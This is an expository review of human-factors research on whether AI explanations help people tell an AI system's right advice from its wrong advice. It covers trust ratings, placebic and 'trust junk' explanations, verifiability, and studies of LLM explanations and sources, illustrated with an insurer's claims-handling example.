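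"Satisfaction" here means almost the opposite of what a satisfaction survey measures. A bookshop that counted sales, or asked customers at the checkout whether the explanation was convincing, would have favoured the chart. Like the insurer's audit, the second rating reveals the problem because it draws on better information than the user had at first.

### Helpfulness, confidence and agreement

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of ratings rising while people got no better at telling an AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. In the study, 208 people fact-checked eight claims with an AI whose verdict was wrong on half of them. For each claim, people chose to use the AI's verdict or call for more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw only a restatement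 of the verdict and the AI's percentage certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

People rated the verdict explanations 3.88 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 3.32 for the restatements. But those given verdict explanations used 76% of the right verdicts and 39% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% and 36% for those given restatements. Discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was about 37 points in both groups.

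The higher rating may still reflect a real benefit, since the explanations may have saved people some reading. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% of those who had verdict explanations. A newsroom might welcome the saved time, but an insurer might worry that its handlers had stopped reading the file.

Ratings of single cases were more informative than each design's average. People rated the usefulness of explanations 5.30 out of 7 when the AI was right and 4.56 when it was wrong, a difference that averaging all of a design's ratings hides.

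Users' confidence is a similarly weak measure. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance did worse. They also cite Lai and Tan, whose participants couldn't accurately estimate how well they had done. Confidence is useful if it drops on the cases people get wrong, because a second person can then check those cases, but average confidence can't show whether it drops on them.

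Agreement rates don't separate following right advice from following wrong advice, though they look more solid than a survey because they measure behaviour. Suppose the insurer's system is right on 80 of every 100 claims and handlers follow it on 80. They would have made no mistakes if they accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice, but 32 mistakes if they rejected 16 pieces of right advice and accepted 16 pieces of wrong advice. Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer has the same flaw, since it shows that the advice influenced them but not whether the influence was good.

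### What researchers measure now

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance and kept 22 of 729 results. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 represent the more careful part of the field, yet even these studies vary greatly in the measures they use.

| Measured by behaviour | Studies | Measured by asking users | Studies |
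|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | Confidence | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Trust in automation scale | 5 |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Mental demand | 5 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 | Perceived trust | 4 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 | Usefulness | 4 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | Understanding | 4 |

Most studies used several measures, and 20 of the 22 asked users for some kind of rating. They measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance. This is a problem when a study has no other measure to balance it, because an explanation that made people reject all of the AI's advice would reduce over-reliance to zero. Some studies avoid this by using the paired measures from Schemmer and colleagues, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

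The choice of participants also limits what a designer can learn from this work. Twenty of the studies used novices, and 7 used a simulated AI. Half of the papers acknowledge the drawback of giving laypeople tasks outside their expertise. A professional claims handler has more to lose from a wrong decision than an online worker, and may know much more about when the system goes wrong. The trust ratings and reliance rates in these studies therefore cannot replace measurements from the people who will use the system.

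### How closely trust ratings follow behaviour

In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, people who reported more trust also used the AI's verdicts more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in reliance between people. But half of the verdicts were wrong, and the correlation does not show whether trusting people accepted the right ones. Schemmer and colleagues found much the same with hotel reviews.

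The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the AI's verdicts within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These are hard to reconcile with a clearly positive correlation overall, because the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or use. The three figures average −0.29, which matches the paper's correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may belong to that measure instead. Until this is resolved, the overall correlation of 0.425 is best treated as provisional.

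More worrying for a designer, people with higher trust were less likely to say that they had based their decisions on the documents. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If trust causes people to check less, an explanation that raises trust could reduce the checking that catches mistakes. The study can't establish that trust has this effect, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task and the study didn't vary their trust experimentally.

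In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable the AI was. People answered 30 questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of two answers. In the first four conversations, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the chatbot's record made no reliable difference.

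Reliance tended to be high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence that the chatbot was wrong, so it matters when a questionnaire is handed out. Claims handlers may not learn for months, if ever, whether a claim was fraudulent. Before then, their ratings reflect how the advice looked, because they have had little chance to find out how good it was.

### The dispute over measuring trust

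Supporters of trust ratings have a reasonable case, because distrust can keep people from using a good system, as it did in the paper mills. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and its explanations. They want these measures used alongside tests of performance.

Ratings can also help to explain under-reliance. Suppose the insurer's records show that handlers don't follow a third of the system's correct advice. They may doubt the system, or they may trust it but lack the time to open the advice screen. The records look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Asking handlers how much they trust the system is an easy way to find out which is the case.

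Some evidence suggests that explanations can shift trust toward better answers when they are honest about weaknesses. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 online workers pairs of AI-written answers and asked which of the two they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant sources, and the other had poor coverage or no sources. People picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. After they saw truthful explanations, they picked it in 165.

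This was a favourable test, because the explanations nearly revealed which answer was better, and some stated outright that an answer had no traceable origin. Even so, people failed to pick the better answer in 135 comparisons, often because the weaker one seemed clearer or more practical. Unlike the usual questionnaire, the study asked people to choose between two answers of known quality. Their trust judgements could therefore be right or wrong, which makes the study closer to a test of whether people can tell better answers from worse ones.

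One argument against optimising explanations for trust is that trust and reliance can differ. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, and that people who distrust a system may still have to rely on it. Increased adoption is also an incomplete argument for optimising for trust. Persuasive explanations increase adoption, but whether that helps depends on how good the advice is and whether people can spot bad advice.

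In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that even well-calibrated trust is the wrong general aim for decision support. "Bidirectional alignment" is the idea that people and AI systems should adapt to each other. Their argument rests on decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where some of the goals, options or outcomes are unknown and may be unknowable.

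They illustrate this with a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the advice was justified, but we can learn almost nothing from that about whether the decision was good. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. A system that offers one answer to accept or reject doesn't help the user choose a strategy or work out what matters.

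Calibration also needs a fixed standard of correctness, and Benk and Sokol argue that large-world decisions rarely have one. The AI may even change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol similarly object that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when the decision problem is already settled.

Benk and Sokol make a conceptual argument, with no experiment and no ready replacement for the measures they criticise. They grant that calibration is valuable for small-world problems, and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Part of the hiker's trouble also has a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the tool identified the shorter path when the hiker needed to know which was safer in a storm. A buyer can catch that kind of mismatch by asking what outcome a system predicts, before measuring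 anyone's trust or reliance.

The objection is fairly weak for the insurer, since a handler has two options and an audit can usually show which was right. It is much stronger for a system that advises people on choosing a career or a medical treatment, where the right answer depends on what the person values. But it doesn't justify using questionnaires instead, because a general trust rating is even less informative about such decisions than a reliance score.

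### What a trust rating can be used for

A trust rating is most useful when read alongside acceptance rates, to help diagnose why users reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Low trust with frequent rejection of correct advice suggests that users underrate the system, while high trust with frequent acceptance of wrong advice suggests that they overrate it. If trust is high and people still reject correct advice, the team should look at workload or the software before rewriting the explanations.

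Trust ratings are more informative when users rate each kind of case separately, such as windscreen and water-damage claims. If handlers trust the insurer's system almost equally on both, an explanation that lowers their trust on water damage may well be an improvement. Stumpf and colleagues also mention betting, in which people stake points on whether the AI is right. Each bet is on a particular answer, so a team can check whether people stake less when the AI is wrong.

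The seminar report lists self-reported trust among the most important measures when someone uses explanations to audit a system, which seems mistaken. An auditor's trust should depend on what the audit finds. If trust counts as a mark of a good explanation, a supplier can score better by reassuring the auditor than by helping them find faults.

Trust ratings can reasonably decide between two designs that lead to equally good decisions, since people are more likely to keep using the one they trust. But the designs must be equally accurate both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, because equal overall accuracy can hide a difference. In the meal-fat experiment, the two designs tied on overall accuracy but differed by 15 points when the advice was wrong.

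## Why an explanation can raise trust whether or not the advice is right

Many of the things that make an explanation convincing, such as its length, its detail or its mere presence, are the same whether the advice is right or wrong. Experiments have isolated several ways these features lead users to accept more advice of both kinds.

### A reason as a sign of competence

People who can give a reason for their advice usually know more than people who can't, so it makes sense to listen to them. But listening to advice because it comes with a reason misleads users when a system can produce a good-sounding reason for any advice, right or wrong.

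Suppose a claims handler knows that the insurer's system is right on 80% of claims. She assumes that it gives convincing explanations for 95% of the claims it gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong. On that assumption, a convincing explanation should make her 88% sure that the advice is right (0.76/0.86). But a fluent language model may be just as convincing when it is wrong. In that case the explanation gives her no information about whether the advice is right, and she should still be only 80% sure.

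An explanation with no content tests this habit most directly. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which they could have guessed.

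Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" explanations, which sounded like reasons but added nothing, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

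| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny, everyone had a background in IT, and a gap of four people in ten could be due to chance. Choosing the salad was neither right nor wrong, so the study can't show over-reliance. One of the placebic explanations also wasn't quite empty, because it included the claim that the recommended meal would give "the best result". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

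Even so, Eiband and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing a real explanation with a placebic one as well as with none, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content made the difference. Lai and Tan made a similar comparison in their hotel-review experiment, where random highlights raised accuracy almost as much as genuine ones.

Users normally revise their opinion of a system when they see it fail, but an explanation can interfere with this too. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, while an automated aid gave its own verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, then came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make mistakes. Students who learned why the aid might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, even when this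 was unwarranted.

The same explanation can therefore help if the aid is good and people have overreacted to a few mistakes, but do harm if the aid is poor. A handler who learns that the insurer's system performs poorly on blurred photographs could use this to decide which claims to check. She could also just feel that she now understands the system, and forgive its mistakes.

Explanations can also lower trust for poor reasons. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use a system that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to them, people significantly underestimated its accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. People will therefore trust a system that works well too little if its reasons seem strange to them.

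Sometimes a plausible explanation doesn't persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some of them saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, one that was plausible but unfaithful. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have an opinion about a pop song, so perhaps the explanation mainly gave them something to disagree with. This may be less likely with a meal-planning app, because few people have an opinion about how it should calculate a plan.

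### True but irrelevant detail

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the effect of detail with a model that nobody should have trusted. It predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers need to pass to practise. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

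Eighty-three people each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. A basic group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

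Average trust was 16.8 in the basic group and 25.3 in the group with full detail. People with full detail agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and followed 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3%. They were also more satisfied with the explanation (34.2 versus 26.4).

Nothing on the screen was false. An auditor who checked every statement would have found no mistakes, because the misleading part was what Correll and colleagues chose to show:

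- They gave the model's accuracy without the 94.8% that would have put it in perspective.
- They displayed grades and other scores that the model ignored, which invited people to imagine that it had weighed them.
- They showed the real exam results of the similar candidates instead of the model's predictions for them. Most Black men in the data had passed, so this helped to hide the fact that the model failed them all.

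In the basic group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the other groups, and nobody in any group fully worked out the model's rule. People who saw more than the basic information rated the model as fairer across races (4.8 out of 7, against 3.9), but ratings of its overall bias and ethics didn't differ reliably between groups.

The averages also suggest, roughly, that full detail made people more willing to agree with the model but no better at spotting its errors. Across all groups, people agreed with the model on 73.9% of candidates and judged 66.6% correctly, which is consistent with a model that was wrong on about one candidate in eight. If the model had that error rate, full detail raised acceptance of its right predictions by about 13 percentage points and of its wrong ones by 14. With or without the detail, people accepted wrong predictions slightly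 more often than right ones, though the figure for wrong predictions rests on very few cases per person.

The experiment doesn't show whether the effect came from the amount of detail or the kind. The full version added two panels, one of which concealed the bias, and no group saw an equal amount of useful information. A long explanation that listed the model's predictions for Black men might have had the opposite effect. Either way, it isn't enough for a buyer to check that an explanation is accurate. It's also worth asking what information would have exposed the system's worst fault and whether the screen shows it.

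### Length and fluency

With language models, the extra material is usually more prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separated the effect of length from the effect of sounding sure. They showed 179 people questions with a model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each answer began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Answers came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

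People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, whatever level of certainty it expressed. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the chance that a person had been more confident in the right one was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions. Guessing would give 50%. The statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the long and short versions.

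Both figures are low partly because of the design. People saw "I am sure" and "I am not sure" on the same questions regardless of how sure the model was, so the wording could not help them judge the answers. The models were also older, and a current model may give readers more useful information in a hundred words. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the assumption that a fuller explanation must be at least as good as a brief one.

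The models' ordinary explanations left out useful information that the models had about whether their answers were right. By the same measure, the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% or 60% for people who read the ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which an explanation's wording matched the model's certainty, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

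This experiment varied length, and the evidence on fluency is less direct. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people why they had made their decisions after reading ChatGPT's explanations of whether a claim was true. People who had accepted wrong explanations often said the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic. People aren't always good at reporting what influenced them, so these answers are suggestive at best.

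### The effort of checking

A user impressed by an explanation could still check the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer look more authoritative or complete from cues that make it easier to check. The insurer's persuasive paragraph is mostly the first kind, while a link to the right page of the repair estimate is the second.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat over-reliance as a choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they would gain by checking, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth the effort. They may do this unconsciously.

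Suppose a claims handler thinks there is a 20% chance that the advice is wrong, and a check would catch half of such mistakes. Each mistake costs her the equivalent of £300 in extra work, so the check is worth £30 to her (0.2 × 0.5 × £300). It takes £20 worth of her time, so she does it. If a fluent explanation then convinces her that the chance of an error is only 10%, the check is worth £15 to her and she skips it, even though it is no harder to do than before. She may also check too little from the insurer's point of view, since a wrongly paid claim can cost the company far more than it costs her.

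Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

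The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, which were hard to solve unaided. One would expect this if people use an explanation to check an answer only when it saves them real work.

Next, the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right, up"), and people had to trace it through the maze themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no lower than with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group followed a wrong suggestion, but it had only 15 people. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

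The written directions didn't make over-reliance any worse than giving no explanation did. If people always took an explanation as a sign of competence, even a hard-to-read one should have raised their trust and led them to check less. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed things known to raise trust, for instance by calling the advice "suggestions" and telling people nothing about the AI's accuracy. Participants had also watched the AI make mistakes in practice rounds. An explanation probably impresses people less when they have recently seen the system fail, and few products begin by showing users the system's mistakes.

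### Does an explanation help only if users can check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Without an explanation, a user can accept the advice on faith and be as accurate as the AI, or work the case out from scratch and be as accurate as they would be alone. To do better than both, the user has to accept the right advice and spend effort on the rest, which requires a quick way to tell whether the advice is right. Many problems allow this because checking a proposed solution takes far less work than finding one, as with a path through a maze.

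Most explanations don't help the user check the answer, because they describe how the model reached it. For example, a model may judge a film review to be positive and highlight the phrases that praise the special effects. The highlights are sensible, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong". A model can also be right for a bad reason, which leads the user to reject good advice. By contrast, a system may say that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlight the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia. The highlighting looks the same as in the film review, but here the user can confirm the answer by reading the highlighted sentence.

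Faithfulness therefore matters little for a single decision. A model could find an answer one way and justify it another, and the justification would still help if the user could check it. The complete list of weights in a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless to a claims handler. Faithful explanations are still valuable for debugging or auditing the model.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier research. Explanations let people verify the answer in five of them, and those were the only ones where explanations clearly helped people beat both the AI and their own unaided performance. However, the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five is also the maze research, so it can't count as separate support.

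They concede that verification is a matter of degree, and expect that highlighting 90% of a path would still help. Verification can also work in only one direction, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. For predictions about the future, such as whether someone will reoffend, nothing in the file can show whether the answer is right. Many business uses of AI involve such predictions, and the theory implies that explanations are unlikely to help with them.

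It is easier to argue that explanations need to let people verify the advice than that letting them verify it is enough. Si and colleagues had 80 people judge whether claims were true, with 16 people receiving each kind of help. One group read passages from Wikipedia, another read ChatGPT's explanation, and a third read both. The figures below are for the claims on which the explanation was wrong.

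| | People right when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|
| Claim alone | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% |
| Explanation | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 43% |

The third group did worse than the first, even though they had the same passages and an explanation with citations to them. They did the reading, spending 2.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people with only the passages and 1.0 for people with only the explanation. It seems that a wrong explanation can bias how people read the evidence against it.

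The groups were small, so the 11-point drop may be partly chance. Some passages also lacked the evidence needed to settle the claim, and ChatGPT was wrong more often in those cases. Fok and Weld could fairly reply that citing an inconclusive passage doesn't allow verification. But missing evidence can't explain the difference between the two groups, because people who had only the passages faced the same gaps and did better.

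Users may also not check the advice even when they can. In the fact-checking study described earlier, people opened the documents less often when they had a prose explanation. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI answers with sources led to less over-reliance, although people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that the sources helped by looking credible. The researchers in that experiment had chosen good sources, but poor sources that look credible could mislead people.

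There is some evidence against the stronger claim as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school-leavers problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, so that few could check the answers themselves. The AI was right half the time, and each kind of explanation went to 25 people. The published results imply these acceptance rates:

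| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though they couldn't verify the answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures seem more favourable than that, since both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones, but the samples are too small to settle the question.

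These results don't refute Fok and Weld outright. Participants only had to judge the AI's answer, so they could reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. The theory also allows for partial verification, and a school-leaver may spot a bad step in a problem she couldn't solve. But if every explanation that helps is then counted as partly verifiable, no experiment could prove the theory wrong. Researchers could test it more fairly by first measuring how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each explanation, then checking whether this predicts which explanation improves their decisions.

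### When the effect should be large or small

Each mechanism predicts different conditions in which an explanation will raise acceptance of wrong advice.

| Mechanism | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| A reason is a sign of competence | Users have no view of their own and rarely see the system fail | Users know the subject, have just seen mistakes, or find the reason odd |
| Irrelevant detail impresses | Users don't know which facts bear on the decision | Users know what evidence to ask for, such as the accuracy of a simple rule |
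| Longer text raises confidence | Users judge the advice mainly from its wording | The text is brief, or its stated certainty matches the system's real certainty |
| Checking costs effort | Checking takes as long as doing the case unaided, and mistakes cost the user little | A mistake is visible at a glance, or costs the user a lot |

All four mechanisms predict a large effect for novices with little to lose, like most participants in these experiments. Experienced claims handlers may be less easily persuaded, but time pressure and slow feedback should increase the effect for them too.

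The mechanisms also call for different remedies, so a team whose handlers accept too much wrong advice needs to know which one is causing this. The insurer could write two equally long explanations for the same water-damage claims, one pointing to the page of the repair estimate that decides the claim and the other adding true but irrelevant facts about the customer. If handlers catch more mistakes with the first, the effort of checking was part of the problem. If they accept wrong advice equally often with both, but less often with a one-line version, length is the more likely cause, and adding page references to a long paragraph won't fix it.

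## What happens to decisions when explanations are added

If an explanation leads people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, their decisions could improve, worsen or stay the same. Several teams have tested which happens among members of the public, looking separately at right and wrong advice.

### The result that changed expectations

Until about 2020, published experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people made better decisions with explained advice than alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in this evidence. In the eight earlier studies it tabulated, the AI would have done better without the person. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved just by copying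 it more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. A comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

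Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw only the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for people who also saw highlighted words. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time.

That lack of change hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

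The researchers also tried showing the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure about a review. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their decisions were not significantly better. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was least sure about, so people who simply became more suspicious would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

Participants clearly preferred explanations based on an expert's highlighting to those based on the AI's own. When the researchers compared the two on the reviews, the expert's version did not make people significantly more accurate. A team choosing by preference would have paid for expert explanations without measurably improving decisions.

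*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment in which the comparison group saw only the AI's predictions. The predictions tended to help people, but explanations again added nothing. This suggests that the earlier failure of explanations was not just because people could already see the AI's confidence.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

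Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the prose explanations that chatbots give with their answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

The third column of the table below gives people's accuracy in the experiment. The last column estimates what their accuracy would have been if Theta had been right 85% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates.

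| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, Theta 50% right | Accuracy, Theta 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 60% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 69% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 71% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

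In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. The net effect on accuracy was slightly positive, but Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two increases, so explanations may not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

When answers came with explanations, people rated the wrong ones about as well justified as the right ones, averaging 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. On wrong answers, explanations raised people's confidence in their decisions from 4.92 to 5.47 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

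Sources did better, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta gave sources for a wrong answer, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. These results may overstate the value of sources, because more careful people may have clicked more, and the links were all real and mostly accurate.

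Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 57% of the time.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. This comparison relies on only three contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

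### Does more persuasive writing do more harm?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much the tone of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. People saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

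The experiment did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that more persuasive writing would make people rely on the AI more and that it would make their decisions less accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase with persuasive ones was of borderline significance. Reliance fell back with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The analysis of those texts found exaggerated and manipulative language.

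The increase in reliance seems to have come largely from people accepting more wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues show this in a chart from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but it is consistent with the unchanged accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it more often with no change in their accuracy, their acceptance rate for wrong predictions must have risen 2.3 times as much as their rate for right ones (0.7/0.3).

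About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% were when they also saw neutral explanations. For the two persuasive styles, the figures were 23% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In this experiment, the neutral explanations increased reliance the most but did not make people more accurate. Auditors may therefore need to do more than remove salesmanship from a system's explanations.

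### Two studies with milder results than their headlines

The previous section used acceptance rates from the experiment in which Palod and colleagues gave school-leavers very hard science problems. Those rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, where recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Half of the AI's answers were right, so the share of wrong answers accepted is 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. For the full reasoning trace, that is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or 55.2%.

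| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 47.3% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

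These results are milder than the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. This is clearest for the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Another table gives slightly different rates, and there people with the trace accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Every kind of explanation reduced it compared with showing no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure without explanations to participants' limited knowledge of the subject, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it means that the explanations gave people useful information. It also contradicts the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations increased false trust.

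Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The apparent benefit of showing arguments on both sides needs a larger test.

The helpfulness ratings matter more for anyone choosing between explanations. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the argument for the answer by far the highest, although another model had written it afterwards and it was not a record of the AI's reasoning. Participants who saw that argument also accepted wrong answers most often. As in the meal-fat experiment, a team that chose the best-rated explanation would have chosen the one that left users worst at catching mistakes.

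In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether cars were worth more than $15,000. They answered before and after seeing advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. Nobody learned the right answers during the task.

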